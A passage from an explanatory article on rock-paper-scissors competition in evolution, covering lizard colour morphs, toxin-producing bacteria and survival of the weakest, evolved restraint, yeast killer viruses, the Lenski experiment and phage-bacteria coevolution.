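This flexibility makes the three-way contest much more durable in simulations. Corl and colleagues ran each model for 1,000 generations with a population of 100, which is close to the number of males on the original outcrop. The old three-variant model lost a variant in 91% of runs. The model with two variants and a fixed 40% of blue carriers turning yellow lost one in 3% of runs. When the carriers split between blue and yellow in the best proportion for the current number of orange males, no run lost a variant. One version of the new model also cycled every six generations, close to the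 pace in the wild, while the old model took 44 generations.

Quick adjustment steadies the lizards, whereas bigger adjustments went with wider cycles among the students. This is probably because the simulated carriers respond to their current rivals, while a population that relies on inheritance alone responds to last year's. Sons of successful orange males inherit the colour just as yellow males are multiplying to exploit it.

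### Success without progress

By 1995 selection had returned to its 1991 pattern, and orange males again had the most females to themselves. They were doing well because yellow males were declining, but they were still vulnerable to them. Each of the three colours had held the advantage in turn, and none had become harder to beat.

The orange variant left more copies while conditions suited it, and its later decline reversed a gain it would not otherwise have had, so its rise was not self-defeating. The data also don't rule out slower improvement within a colour. Corl and colleagues found unusually little variation among copies of the blue variant, which hints that an improved version recently replaced older ones.

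The lizards are a much weaker guide to an agent that can redesign itself. No male can study yellow's tactics and develop a counter to them. Even a blue carrier only picks between two existing roles, and the switch from yellow to blue is irreversible. A competitor that could invent a fourth strategy might escape the cycle or create a longer one.

### Populations that lost a colour

The cycle can also break when one of the colours disappears. Corl led an earlier study of the species across its range, reported by UC Santa Cruz (2010). In a newer paper, Corl and colleagues count eight collapses of the three-colour system, though it has lasted for millions of years overall. Friedman and colleagues list seven independent losses of yellow and two of blue.

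Friedman and colleagues attribute much of this to climate. Yellow males father most of their young late in the season, so a short, cool summer takes away their best chance to breed. With local temperatures as input, their model predicted the mix of colours across the range fairly well, though less well for yellow than for the other two.

After yellow disappears, the outcome depends on which colours rank second and third in the payoff table. Under the earlier estimates, orange should take over completely, because a blue male among orange males does worse than another orange male would. Under the newer estimates, the blue male does better, so the two colours can coexist. Both outcomes occur in northern populations. Where orange has taken over, it persists because yellow is absent, and it could be vulnerable if the yellow sneakers returned.

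Sinervo and Calsbeek (2006) argued in *The Developmental, Physiological, Neural and Genetical Causes and Consequences of Frequency-Dependent Selection* that such losses can start new species, because a population with a simpler mating system then evolves in its own direction. The end of a contest may therefore lead to lasting change, even if the contest itself produced no lasting progress.

### Looking for the circle in other lizards

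Biologists disagree about how common these contests are. Sinervo and Calsbeek turned published data on four mating systems into payoff matrices, found a circle in three of the four, and concluded that rock-paper-scissors dynamics are common in nature. Twenty years later, Corl and colleagues still call examples outside the side-blotched lizard rare. Finding a circle in a payoff matrix is easier than showing that a population goes round it, which takes years of counting.

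The European common lizard (*Zootoca vivipara*) is the best second example of this contest among lizards. Its males are orange, white or yellow, and UC Santa Cruz described the contest as force beating cooperation, cooperation beating deception and deception beating force. The colours cycle every three to four years at low elevations and every six to eight years higher up. These cycles are surprisingly fast for an animal that can live 13 years, because each new generation mixes with older ones and changes the population only slightly.

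In *Cumulative frequency-dependent selective episodes allow for rapid morph cycles* (2014), San-Jose, Peñalver-Alcázar and colleagues tested whether selection is strong enough to drive such cycles. They stocked six outdoor enclosures with similar mixes of adult males, then added young males that were mostly orange-type in three enclosures and mostly white-type in the other three. Where orange was becoming more common, males scored as half white and half yellow fathered young with an average of 2.5 females each, compared with 0.4 for pure orange males. Where white was becoming more common, pure orange males averaged 3.7 females and the white-yellow males fathered no young.

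The most successful males had about 1.6 times as many mates as the others. In a model of the species, rapid cycles require a ratio of at least 1.3 and better survival among the successful males' young. The experiment found better survival too. This is strong evidence that success depends on which colours are becoming common. But the experiment tests only two parts of the cycle, because no enclosure's population was shifting towards yellow. The averages are also rough, with three enclosures on each side of the comparison.

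Common wall lizards (*Podarcis muralis*) also come in orange, white and yellow. In *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use*, Abalos, Pérez i de Lanuza and colleagues (2020) found no sign of the competing mating strategies that many biologists had assumed went with these colours, as in side-blotched lizards. They tracked a wild population in the Pyrenees for five years and stocked ten enclosures with equal numbers of each colour. The colours did not differ in how much space they used, how they behaved towards other lizards or how many young they had. Because the enclosures held equal numbers, they couldn't reveal an advantage that appears only when a colour is rare, but a contest between mating strategies would still require males of different colours to behave differently.

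Even so, the wall lizards' colours had coexisted for millions of years until a new form began to displace them. *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (2026) describes how a newly evolved set of traits is removing the variants behind the other colours. The Max Planck Society's *‘Hulk’ wall lizards cause millions of years of color diversity to disappear* (2026) reports that this aggressive form is spreading from the area around Rome. Across 220 populations, yellow and orange disappear where the new form arrives, while white remains. The researchers think the new form disrupts the competition that used to protect rare colours. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the Pyrenean enclosures, where colour made no difference to how males competed, unless being rare helps in a way that Abalos and colleagues did not measure.

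## Toxin-making bacteria and the survival of the weakest

Biologists can roughly control how strong a strain of bacteria is and see whether a stronger strain spreads, which they can't do with orange lizards. When three strains each beat one rival and lose to the other, extra strength often harms the strain that has it.

### Three strains on a plate and in a flask

The strains all belong to *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. Producers make a colicin, a toxin that kills sensitive bacteria, and a protein that protects producers from it. Resistant bacteria have an altered surface molecule that keeps colicin out. The altered molecule also lets in fewer nutrients, according to Stanford University's *'Rock-paper-scissors' preserves biodiversity in bacterial neighborhoods*, so resistant bacteria grow more slowly than sensitive ones. They still outgrow producers, which are slowed more by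 carrying the toxin genes. Producers therefore displace sensitive bacteria, sensitive bacteria displace resistant ones, and resistant bacteria displace producers.

In an experiment published in 2002, Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues at Stanford and Yale grew the three strains together on plates for a week. Every day they pressed each plate onto velvet, then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet to transfer a sample of the bacteria with its spatial pattern intact. All three strains stayed abundant, in patches that moved across the surface as each strain displaced another. In shaken flasks of broth, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels.

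The difference came from mixing rather than from growth in liquid. When the team pressed some plates onto the velvet several times at different angles, scrambling the pattern at every transfer, the results were very similar to those in the flasks. In a mixed population, colicin reaches sensitive bacteria everywhere. Once the sensitive bacteria are gone, producers compete only with the resistant strain, which grows faster. On an undisturbed plate, a sensitive patch far from any producer is safe for a while and can spread into resistant territory.

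It is less obvious why the resistant strain is the one that survives, since it makes no toxin and grows more slowly than the sensitive strain.

### How a stronger strain helps its own enemy

A year earlier, Frean and Abraham (2001), in *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest*, had used a simple model to argue that the least competitive of three species in a circle is the least likely to die out. Mansfield (2006), in *Stability and Evolution in Rock-paper-scissors Ecologies*, sets out their equations. Let r, s and p be the shares of rock, scissors and paper in a well-mixed population. Rock replaces scissors at rate a, scissors replaces paper at rate b, and paper replaces rock at rate c. Then

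dr/dt = r × (a × s − c × p)

ds/dt = s × (b × p − a × r)

dp/dt = p × (c × r − b × s)

In each bracket, the first term is what the species wins from its victim and the second is what it loses to its enemy. Every gain is somebody else's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors with w = l, so the shares keep repeating the same closed loop around a balance point. At the balance point all three brackets are zero, which gives

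r = b/(a + b + c), s = c/(a + b + c), p = a/(a + b + c)

Rock's own rate, a, appears only in the denominator of rock's share, so raising it makes the share smaller. A species' share rises with its victim's rate, as *Ternary Plots*, a university teaching page from SIUE, also states.

Mansfield's example has a = 0.4, b = 0.6 and c = 1, so the balance point is 30% rock, 50% scissors and 20% paper. If rock's rate jumps from 0.4 to 0.9 when the population is at that point, rock at first grows at a proportional rate of 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.25 per unit of time, and it climbs to about 42%. But rock is now destroying scissors, which had been keeping paper in check. Paper multiplies and displaces rock, which falls to about 11% before the next circuit begins. Averaged over a whole circuit, the population is 24% rock, 40% scissors and 36% paper. Rock's share is a fifth smaller than before its rate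 increased, and paper's has nearly doubled.

The damage can be worse in a finite population, where chance moves the shares from one circuit to another until a species dies out. The species most at risk is the one that is rarest at the balance point, which is paper at the original rates. In a population of 10,000, the circuit that brings paper down to a single individual never takes rock below about 15 or scissors below about 170. Once paper is gone, nothing can displace rock, so rock eliminates scissors and survives alone, despite being the slowest species. Raising rock's rate to 0.9, however, makes rock the rarest species at the balance point, and therefore the likely first to die out rather than the likely sole survivor.

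The weakest species has this advantage whichever way the circle runs, because its enemy is always the species with the weakest victim:

| Order of the circle | Weakest (0.4) | Middle (0.6) | Strongest (1) | Likely to die out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest beats middle, middle beats strongest, strongest beats weakest | 30% | 50% | 20% | Strongest |
| Weakest beats strongest, strongest beats middle, middle beats weakest | 50% | 20% | 30% | Middle |

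Frean and Abraham also argued that the weakest species can be expected to have the largest population. With these rates, it does in only one of the two orders, so a species that is likely to survive is not necessarily the most common. Averaged over both orders, the weakest species does have the largest population (40%, against 35% for the middle species and 25% for the strongest).

Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues (2009) simulated populations of up to 10,000 in *Zero-One Survival Behavior of Cyclically Competing Species* and found that the weakest species usually wins once there are more than about 100 individuals. The weakest species' chance of winning approaches 100% as the population grows.

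A different rule applies in populations of fewer than about 20. With only one individual of each species, the first replacement decides the winner. If scissors replaces paper, for example, rock has no enemy left and wins. At Mansfield's rates, rock has a 30% chance of winning, scissors 50% and paper 20%, so the middle species is the most likely to win.

Berr and colleagues apply their rule to the flasks. They interpret Kerr's growth measurements as showing that the resistant strain displaces its victim most slowly, which makes it the weakest of the three and the expected winner. The rule fits, but only after the fact, and there is a simpler explanation. The resistant strain beats the producer, which is the strongest of the three. Once the producer has quickly killed off the sensitive strain, the only strain left to compete with it is the one that beats it, however weak. Both explanations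 predict the same winner in Kerr's three-strain cycle.

### Reversing the circle

In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020) built bacteria that could distinguish between the two explanations. They also considered Kerr's week-long experiment too short to show that coexistence lasts. Their three *E. coli* strains, called red, green and blue, each made a toxin. Each strain was immune to its own toxin and to that of the strain it was meant to attack, so it could kill one rival and be killed only by the other.

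The strains grew at similar rates, but their toxins differed in strength. Liao and colleagues measured this by putting two strains at a time on a plate and copying the growth to a fresh plate every 24 hours:

| Strain | Effect of its toxin | Time to eliminate its victim | Victim in the first circle | Victim in the reversed circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Stops cells making proteins | Under 5 days | Green | Blue |
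| Green | Digests DNA | 6 days | Blue | Red |
| Blue | Damages the cell membrane | 7 days | Red | Green |

Tests in liquid gave the same ranking. When all three strains shared a plate, the blue strain, which had the weakest toxin, usually won. Liao and colleagues scattered the bacteria at random at five densities, and blue took over four of the five plates. Blue also took over when a robot placed the colonies in a regular grid at three densities. The strains coexisted for longer when the plates started with fewer bacteria, because the colonies had room to grow large and the cells at their edges shielded those inside from toxin.

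In this first circle, blue is both the weakest strain and the one that beats red, the strongest, so either fact could explain its victories. Liao and colleagues therefore swapped the second immunity gene in each strain, which reversed the circle but kept the relative strengths of the toxins. Green now beat red, so green should have won overall if the winner is the strain that beats the strongest. Blue won again, which supports the explanation that the weakest strain wins.

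Blue wins in both circles because it is weak. It kills its victim slowly, so the victim has time to wipe out the only strain that can kill blue. Blue then has as long as it needs to finish off the victim. The victim is red in the first circle, where it wipes out green, and green in the reversed circle, where it wipes out red.

This is good evidence against the simpler explanation, but something else about blue may have helped it win. Red and green release their toxins by bursting some of their cells, while blue exports its toxin through the membrane. The strains' similar growth rates make it less likely that this difference decided the contest. Blue also won in both circles in a computer model where the strains differed only in the strength of their toxins. A more direct test would be to weaken red's toxin and change nothing else.

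### When the weakest doesn't win

Liao and colleagues ran each density once, so the plates show only roughly how often blue wins. On the fifth random plate, all three strains were still present when the experiment ended after 30 days. Blue had almost covered the plate, but a small patch of green had survived red's first attack. Green then spread into blue's territory, and red spread into green's.

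The team used the computer model, a grid of 150 by 150 sites, to test whether this was due to chance. They kept the strongest and weakest toxins fixed, varied the strength of the middle one, and ran each setting 100 times. If green's toxin was nearly as strong as red's, blue always won. If it was somewhat weaker, all three strains could coexist. If it was nearly as weak as blue's, green was the most likely winner. The real strains fell in a range where blue usually wins but all three occasionally coexist, which fits the one exceptional plate.

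Green can only win if red, its enemy, dies out first. Large population swings early in a run, before the strains approach a balance, may allow this. *Predominance of the weakest species in Lotka-Volterra and May-Leonard implementations* (2019) found that the weakest species generally has the advantage on large grids, but that on smaller ones such swings can make survival depend heavily on grid size and run length. In Liao and colleagues' model, the more of the grid blue occupied at the start, the less likely it was to take over, probably because a large blue population kills off red before red has eliminated green.

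Red, with the strongest toxin, never won when the strains started in a grid, in stripes or in three separate clusters. The clusters allowed coexistence for a wider range of toxins. Red could win when the strains started in rings, with red in the centre, green around it and blue on the outside. Green shielded red from blue, and if green killed off blue in time, red could then kill green safely. A strong competitor can therefore win if a third competitor eliminates its enemy before that enemy can reach it.

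With only two strains on the plate, a stronger toxin is an advantage. It becomes a disadvantage only when the victim also holds back the attacker's enemy, and in surveys of microbes, most strains can be ranked rather than forming a circle. Even within a circle, local contact changes the outcome. In Mansfield's simulations of 1,000 randomly mixing individuals, the species' shares swung more and more widely until two of the three species died out. When individuals could replace only their neighbours, the shares settled close to the balance point and stayed there. As the distance over which offspring could spread shrank, stability suddenly began to rise faster than exponentially at a certain point. Stability was greatest when offspring could spread slightly farther than the nearest neighbour.

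### Why the faster mutant spreads anyway

Liao and colleagues suggest that the disadvantage of having the strongest toxin could stop bacteria from evolving ever deadlier ones. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it compared whole strains. Evolution usually starts with a single mutant among its relatives, and a stronger toxin could benefit that mutant even if it would put the whole strain at a disadvantage.

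Take ordinary rock, which replaces scissors at rate 0.4, and add a few mutants that do so at rate 0.9. In a well-mixed population both kinds meet the same scissors and lose to the same paper. The losses cancel when the two are compared, so the mutants' proportional growth rate is higher by

(0.9 − 0.4) × s

The mutants gain on ordinary rock as long as there are any scissors. If scissors stay at about 50%, a mutant that starts as one rock in a thousand makes up half of all rocks after about 28 units of time. The extra paper that the mutants bring about displaces both kinds of rock equally fast. Ordinary rock therefore gains nothing from its restraint, and the mutants' share of rock keeps growing while rock as a whole declines.

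The change is self-defeating for rock as a whole, which ends up with 24% of the population instead of 30%, but not for the mutant, which always does better than the relatives it competes with. A single owner of all the rocks would do best to leave the rate at 0.4, but under natural selection no one controls them all. Frean and Abraham compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. In their model, though, the effect helps to maintain diversity instead of causing a collapse.

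The calculation changes if relatives live together in patches. The mutants still take over their own patch, but the extra enemies arrive mainly there, so more restrained patches elsewhere escape most of the harm. *The Evolution of Restraint in Bacterial Biofilms Under Nontransitive Competition* (2008) simulated producer, sensitive and resistant *E. coli* whose toxicity and death rates could evolve. The strains stopped short of the most competitive values only if they both competed in a circle and interacted locally. *Clonal selection prevents tragedy of the commons when neighbors compete* (2012) describes the same conflict among species that overgrow one another, where fast growth helps the individual but harms the species.

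### Testing restraint in the laboratory

Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011), in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, looked for this effect in living bacteria. They concentrated on the resistant strain because it was the most likely to evolve faster growth. Resistance slows growth, and later mutations often make up for that.

Nahum and colleagues grew producer, sensitive and resistant bacteria in 192 small wells. Every 12 hours they diluted the contents into fresh medium, and each well had a one-third chance of receiving a few bacteria from another well. In one treatment the migrants came only from the four adjacent wells, and in another they could come from any well. In a third treatment the resistant strain lived alone, with migration only between neighbours. Each treatment had five replicates and ran for 36 transfers, or 18 days. They then took eight resistant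 samples from each replicate and had them compete against the strain's ancestor.

The resistant bacteria that had evolved in the full community with local migration were the poorest competitors. Those that had evolved in the full community with wide migration, or alone, did significantly better. So both the circle of rivals and the local migration mattered, as the simulations had predicted. Slower growth is the most likely reason for the difference, though the competition tests don't measure growth directly.

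Nahum and colleagues checked several other possible explanations for the poor competitors. The bacteria don't seem to have had fewer generations in which to improve, since the number of cell divisions didn't differ significantly between treatments. Slower spread of good mutations under local migration doesn't seem to explain the result either, since the best competitors of all came from the strain that lived alone with local migration. It also seems unlikely that producers blocked some routes to faster growth, such as becoming sensitive again. Resistant bacteria met producers most often under wide migration, where they evolved to be about as competitive as those living alone, and none of the samples from any treatment had become sensitive.

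The hardest alternative explanation to exclude was that rival strains split the resistant population into separate patches, which kept good mutations from spreading. To test this, the researchers simulated a resistant population that lived alone but was confined to the same shifting patches as one in a full community. Its mutants couldn't affect how long a patch lasted. At first, this population evolved slower growth than a well-mixed one, though not as slow as in the full community, but after 400 cycles the effect of the patches alone had disappeared. When the researchers instead kept the full community and shuffled the contents of the resistant wells every cycle, the slower growth also disappeared.

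The remaining explanation is that fast-growing patches destroy themselves. In one simulation, a patch of faster resistant mutants first spread through the neighbouring resistant wells. It then displaced the producers next to it, which had protected it by killing the sensitive bacteria on their far side. The sensitive bacteria moved in and wiped out the mutants. Slower resistant patches took longer to displace the producers next to them, so they stayed protected longer.

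The experiment lasted only 36 transfers, a short time for evolution, so it is uncertain how long restraint would last in the laboratory. All three strains also survived the experiment under wide migration, but the community tended to lose strains in longer simulations of that treatment.

Researchers also disagree about what selection favours. Johnson and Seinen found in 2002, according to Mansfield, that when one of the three rates could evolve in a spatial simulation, it rose to a limit and stopped. They attributed this to competition between groups of species, which the more stable groups win. Mansfield measured stability in several ways, found no sign of such a force, and argued that it isn't needed, because very competitive individuals tend to die out in their own area. Nahum and colleagues' experiment can also be explained without competition between whole communities, since it is enough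 that fast growers win inside a patch of resistant bacteria and that patches of slow growers last longer.

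## Microbes tested against their ancestors and their enemies

Biologists can make evolved bacteria compete against their own ancestors, as Nahum and colleagues did, because microbes survive freezing. Researchers take samples from an evolving population at regular intervals, add glycerol to protect the cells and store them at −80°C. The cells start growing again when they thaw, even years later. The same method works for yeast, but biologists can't use it to test lizards against ancestors from a hundred generations back.

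To compare two strains, researchers mix them, let them grow under the conditions in which they evolved, and count both. They need some way to tell the strains apart, such as a fluorescent protein in one of them. If the ratio of strain A to strain B goes from R₀ to R over t generations, A's advantage per generation is

s = (ln R − ln R₀)/t

A strain with an advantage of 3.8% that starts as half of the mixture makes up 87% of it after 50 generations.

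Researchers can use frozen samples to test whether a lineage that kept beating its immediate predecessors ended up weaker than its ancestor, and whether an enemy that keeps changing turns its opponent into a specialist or a generalist.

### A yeast lineage that lost to its ancestor

Paquin and Adams reported the first reversal of this kind in 1983. They grew baker's yeast in chemostats, vessels with a steady inflow of fresh medium, and kept glucose scarce. Each later sample beat the one before it, but fitness measured against the original strain sometimes fell. De Visser and Lenski suggest that waste products built up in the medium and affected the competition, though nobody identified the exact mechanism (*Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XI. Rejection of non-transitive interactions*, 2002).

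Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, doubt that these samples formed a single line of descent. Large yeast populations usually contain several competing lineages at once, so a later sample may be a cousin of the earlier one rather than its descendant. The reported takeovers also seem too fast. Even a mutant with a 30% advantage, about the largest known under these conditions, needs about 150 generations to take over a population of four billion cells. Paquin and Adams reported four takeovers in 245 generations in one kind of yeast and six in 305 generations in another. Takeovers can overlap, because a second mutation can arise in cells that already carry the first, so this arithmetic isn't conclusive. But it makes a circle of wins and losses among related lineages a likelier explanation than a single lineage evolving to lose to its own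 ancestor.

Buskirk and colleagues had a much better-documented case. Their laboratory had kept about 600 yeast populations in small wells for 1,000 generations, diluting each population about a thousandfold every day. In one well, yeast from the end of the experiment lost to the ancestor. The team thawed yeast from three points in that well's history and tested every pair:

| Later yeast | Earlier yeast | Later yeast's advantage per generation |
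|---|---|---|
| Generation 335 | Ancestor | 3.8% |
| Generation 1,000 | Generation 335 | 1.2% |
| Generation 1,000 | Ancestor | Often negative (about 5% expected) |
| Generation 1,000 | Ancestor without its virus | 4.3% |

The virus in the last row is a "killer virus", which lives inside yeast cells and passes only to their offspring. It makes its host release a toxin and protects the host from that toxin. The ancestor had both traits. By generation 335 the lineage no longer made the toxin but was still immune, and by generation 1,000 it had lost its immunity too. The yeast's own genes had improved along the way, so it easily beat an ancestor without the virus, but it usually lost to the original ancestor because of the toxin.

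Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, explain the two losses by lack of use. Making toxin gives no advantage when every competitor is immune, and immunity gives none once no competitor makes toxin. This explains why the losses did no harm at the time, but not why the altered viruses spread. When Buskirk and colleagues put the altered virus from generation 335 into ancestral yeast, the yeast's fitness didn't change, so dropping the toxin gave the yeast no measurable advantage.

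The altered viruses were outcompeting the original virus inside the cell. Each yeast cell contains about 100 virus particles, and those that multiply best become more common whether or not they help the host. To isolate this competition, the researchers bred cells that contained both the original virus and an altered one, then restarted each line from a single cell seven times, at 48-hour intervals. That left little room for competition between cells, and every line still lost its ability to kill. As with the toxin-making bacteria, a change that benefited the mutants created a weakness in the larger group they belonged to.

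The change did not put the yeast at a disadvantage in the well where it happened, because no yeast there still made the toxin. It could be a serious weakness outside the laboratory. *A Comprehensive Structural and Functional Analysis of Saccharomyces Killer Toxins* reports that half of the tested strains of this yeast species produce a killer toxin, though not always the same one.

Even so, a few ancestors returning to the well would have lost to the late yeast, because the ancestor wins only when it is common enough to produce plenty of toxin. The side-blotched lizards' cycle keeps going because a rare colour can spread, but this yeast cycle would stop unless many toxin producers arrived at once.

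Buskirk and colleagues also tested 142 populations with the same ancestor. By generation 1,000, about half had lost some or all of their killing ability, and about 10% had lost their immunity as well. None had regained either ability. The first step towards a reversal is therefore common, but the researchers demonstrated a complete reversal in only one population. Of 57 populations with altered killing or immunity whose viruses the team sequenced, 42 carried one of three mutations that were probably already present at low frequency in the culture that founded all the populations.

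### Twenty thousand generations up a ladder

De Visser and Lenski looked for reversals over a much longer period and found none. They used an experiment in which 12 populations of *E. coli* had evolved for 20,000 generations on scarce glucose. Measured against the ancestor, the bacteria had improved quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Progress may really have slowed, but comparison with such a distant ancestor may also have missed large gains that later bacteria were still making over their recent predecessors.

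These explanations predict different results when evolved bacteria compete with one another. If W(C:B) is the fitness of C relative to B, and A is the ancestor, then in transitive competition

W(C:B) = W(C:A)/W(B:A)

Suppose that, against the ancestor, B scores 1.4 and C, which evolved later, scores 1.5. C should then score only about 1.07 (1.5 / 1.4) against B. If C had gained as much on B as B had on the ancestor, it would score 1.4 against B.

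De Visser and Lenski took 21 samples from one population, spaced 1,000 generations apart, and tested each against five opponents spaced 5,000 generations apart. They ran each pairing three times, for a total of 315 contests. The age of the sample and the choice of opponent explained more than 93% of the variation in the results. Unusual results for particular pairings, where a cycle would show up, explained less than 2% and were not statistically significant. The gains over successive 5,000-generation stretches also added up to the total gain over the ancestor.

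The slowdown was therefore real, and later generations in this population generally outcompeted earlier ones. The conditions favoured that outcome, since Lenski's team had chosen shaken flasks and low glucose partly to limit interactions between types. De Visser and Lenski also note that a different one of the 12 populations contains two types that persist because each does better when rare. Their result is strong evidence against large reversals in one simple environment, but much weaker evidence about environments where microbes poison or feed one another.

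Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, found small departures from a strict ladder even in this environment. They tested strains carrying one or two of five mutations that commonly spread early in the *E. coli* experiment, at four starting frequencies from about 1% to 99%. In about 80% of the pairings, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and it usually shrank as the strain spread.

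Much of this has a simple cause. In each daily cycle the bacteria grow until the glucose runs out. A faster strain gains

s = T × (its growth rate − its rival's growth rate)

where T is the time until the food is gone. When the faster strain is in the majority, it uses up the food sooner, which shortens T and leaves less time to build a lead. If it grows 10% faster than its rival and ten hours of growth are possible when the rival dominates, only about nine are possible when the faster strain dominates, and its lead per cycle shrinks by about 9%.

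This effect can shrink an advantage but can't turn it into a disadvantage, so it slows a winning mutant without creating a cycle. In at least two pairings the advantage did change sign, so both strains could coexist and something besides glucose affected the outcome. Ascensao and colleagues also found nontransitivity, but they apply the word to any result that differs from the prediction of W(C:A)/W(B:A), converted to their scale. Even a lead that is larger or smaller than expected counts. Strains that are nontransitive in this sense can still have a clear ranking, so these findings are compatible with de Visser and Lenski's.

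Unrelated bacteria can be ranked too. In *Co-occurring soil bacteria exhibit a robust competitive hierarchy*, Higgins, Friedman and colleagues tested 20 strains from the same soil against one another. If every pairing had a winner and the winners were random, about 285 of the 1,140 possible trios would form circles. Higgins and colleagues found no significant excess of circles or other nontransitive patterns, and the strong ranking held in several environments. When all 20 strains competed together, only three of the most competitive survived. All 20 coexist in the soil, which the team attributes to conditions that vary from place to place and over time. Greig and Ono, by contrast, call circular interactions common in nature. Both could be right, since a uniform laboratory culture removes many of the differences that might let a weaker competitor win somewhere.

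### What a changing enemy breeds

In these experiments, the main rivals were relatives competing for the same food. Phages, the viruses that attack bacteria, face a different kind of opponent, because the bacteria gain directly from anything that defeats the virus. Phages also evolve quickly enough for researchers to follow how both sides change during an experiment.

In *The evolution of specificity in evolving and coevolving antagonistic interactions*, Poullain, Gandon and colleagues (2007) studied the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage that kills it. They started six pairs of populations and transferred them to fresh medium every two days, 16 times in all. In one treatment, they transferred bacteria and phages together, so both could adapt. In the other, they transferred only the phages and added fresh ancestral bacteria each time, so the phages' target never changed.

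The phages with a fixed target became specialists. They multiplied faster on the ancestral bacteria than their own ancestors had, but couldn't infect a wider range of bacteria. The phages with a changing target became able to infect more kinds of bacteria, while their growth on the ancestral bacteria stayed about the same.

For a closer look, Poullain and colleagues took 24 phages from one population of each treatment and tested them on 24 bacteria that had coevolved with phages:

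| Phages evolved on | Average number of the 24 bacteria infected | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanging bacteria | 0.54 | 0–2 |
| Coevolving bacteria | 4.46 | 0–10 |

Coevolution gave the phages much broader host ranges on average, but not all became generalists. Every phage infected fewer than half of the 24 bacteria, and some infected none. The bacteria that narrow phages could infect tended to be a subset of those that broader phages could infect. We would expect this pattern if a phage that overcomes a new defence can still infect bacteria that lack it. In the Red Queen's fluctuating mode, where infection works like a lock and key, a phage would instead lose old hosts as it gained new ones.

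The breadth was also limited to variants of the strain the phages had evolved on. Coevolved phages of this kind could infect more of those variants, but none of the other *P. fluorescens* strains that researchers tried.

Hall, Scanlan and Buckling (2011), in *Bacteria-phage coevolution and the emergence of generalist pathogens*, asked why coevolution produces this breadth. They exposed phages of the same kind to new types of bacteria that didn't evolve. Phages that adapted to these bacteria had narrower host ranges than coevolved phages. They were also less virulent at first, but became equally virulent after more time on the same host.

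Even with extra time, phages on a fixed host did not evolve a broad host range, because that required several different mutations. Selection on a fixed host stops favouring new ways to infect once the phage has one that works. A coevolving host keeps adding defences, and each new defence favours another mutation in the phage. Hall, Scanlan and Buckling concluded that phages with a broad host range evolve only through repeated rounds of coevolution.

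Facing many opponents at once can also produce generalists. *Host diversity slows bacteriophage adaptation* describes an experiment in which another phage, øJB01, lived alongside different numbers of bacterial types. With more types present, phages were more likely to evolve into generalists, but they adapted more slowly. The paper also models how a larger choice of hosts can favour generalists with low fitness.

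### What breadth costs

Among the coevolved phages, those that infected more types of bacteria tended to do less damage to each. Poullain and colleagues measured how much a phage reduced the growth of the bacteria it could infect, and fitted a straight line:

reduction in growth = 0.395 − 0.019 × number of types infected

A phage that infects one type should therefore reduce its host's growth by about 38%, and one that infects ten types by about 21%. In a population made up of a single type, the narrow phage does nearly twice as much damage. If the bacteria are spread evenly over many types, the broad phage does more, because it can attack ten times as many of them. (Damage to bacteria is only a rough guide to how many offspring a phage leaves.)

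The evidence for this trade-off is modest. It comes from about 20 phages in a single population, and the number of types infected explains only 24% of the variation. The trade-off is also not universal. Maurin and colleagues (2025) evolved a phage on susceptible and resistant strains of *Salmonella*, and the resulting populations infected more strains and were also more virulent. Some of the responsible mutations changed the parts of the phage's tail that recognise the bacterium. If infecting more strains has little or no downside, the usual argument for specialists fails, at least until further improvements require a trade-off.

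### When an arms race turns into a cycle

Frozen samples can also distinguish the Red Queen's escalating mode, or arms race, from its fluctuating mode, or fluctuating selection. In a time-shift experiment, researchers test phages from one date against bacteria from the past, the present and the future. Testing several past dates is essential, as *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* explains. These invented figures for phages from month 6 illustrate the difference:

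| Bacteria from | Infected in an arms race | Infected under fluctuating selection |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 90% | 30% |
| Month 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Month 6 | 60% | 50% |
| Month 7 | 30% | 30% |

In both an arms race and fluctuating selection, the phages do better against last month's bacteria than against next month's, so a researcher who tested only months 5 to 7 couldn't tell the two apart. In an arms race the phages also defeat the oldest bacteria, whose defences are weakest, while under fluctuating selection they have lost the ability to infect many types that used to be common.

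Short laboratory experiments with bacteria and phages usually find arms races. In *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011) followed *P. fluorescens* and its phage for longer and found that the escalation slowed, while fluctuating selection continued and became more important. They attribute the slowdown to a growing fitness disadvantage of being a generalist, for both the bacteria and the phages.

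If each added defence slows growth more than the last, bacteria can keep adapting without accumulating defences. Suppose each extra defence saves a bacterium 10% of its offspring, but the first reduces its growth by 2%, the second by 5% and the third by 12%. Bacteria gain by adding two defences but lose by adding a third. They can still gain by changing which two they have. If most bacteria carry defences X and Y, phages that overcome that pair will spread, and bacteria with X and Z will then do better. Once those bacteria become common, phages adapt to them, and the earlier pair may become useful again.

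In *High parasite diversity maintained after an alga-virus coevolutionary arms race*, Lievens, Kühn and colleagues (2024) studied a completed arms race between a single-celled alga and a virus that kills it, which had evolved together for 90 days. In the two cultures they examined, the alga's resistance increased in three steps, and the virus's host range widened in between. The third step, detected on day 67 in one culture and day 62 in the other, produced algae that could resist viruses from every date in the experiment.

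The virus survived this broad resistance. Earlier studies found that some susceptible algae persist alongside resistant ones because the resistant ones grow more slowly, and the virus kept multiplying in these cultures too. Viruses with narrower and broader host ranges coexisted until the end in fluctuating proportions, and those with the widest range never took over. Lievens and colleagues suspect that a mixture of fluctuating selection and chance was responsible. A generalist that nearly wins a contest can therefore make room for specialists again, because it has removed much of the threat that made its defences worth their drawbacks.

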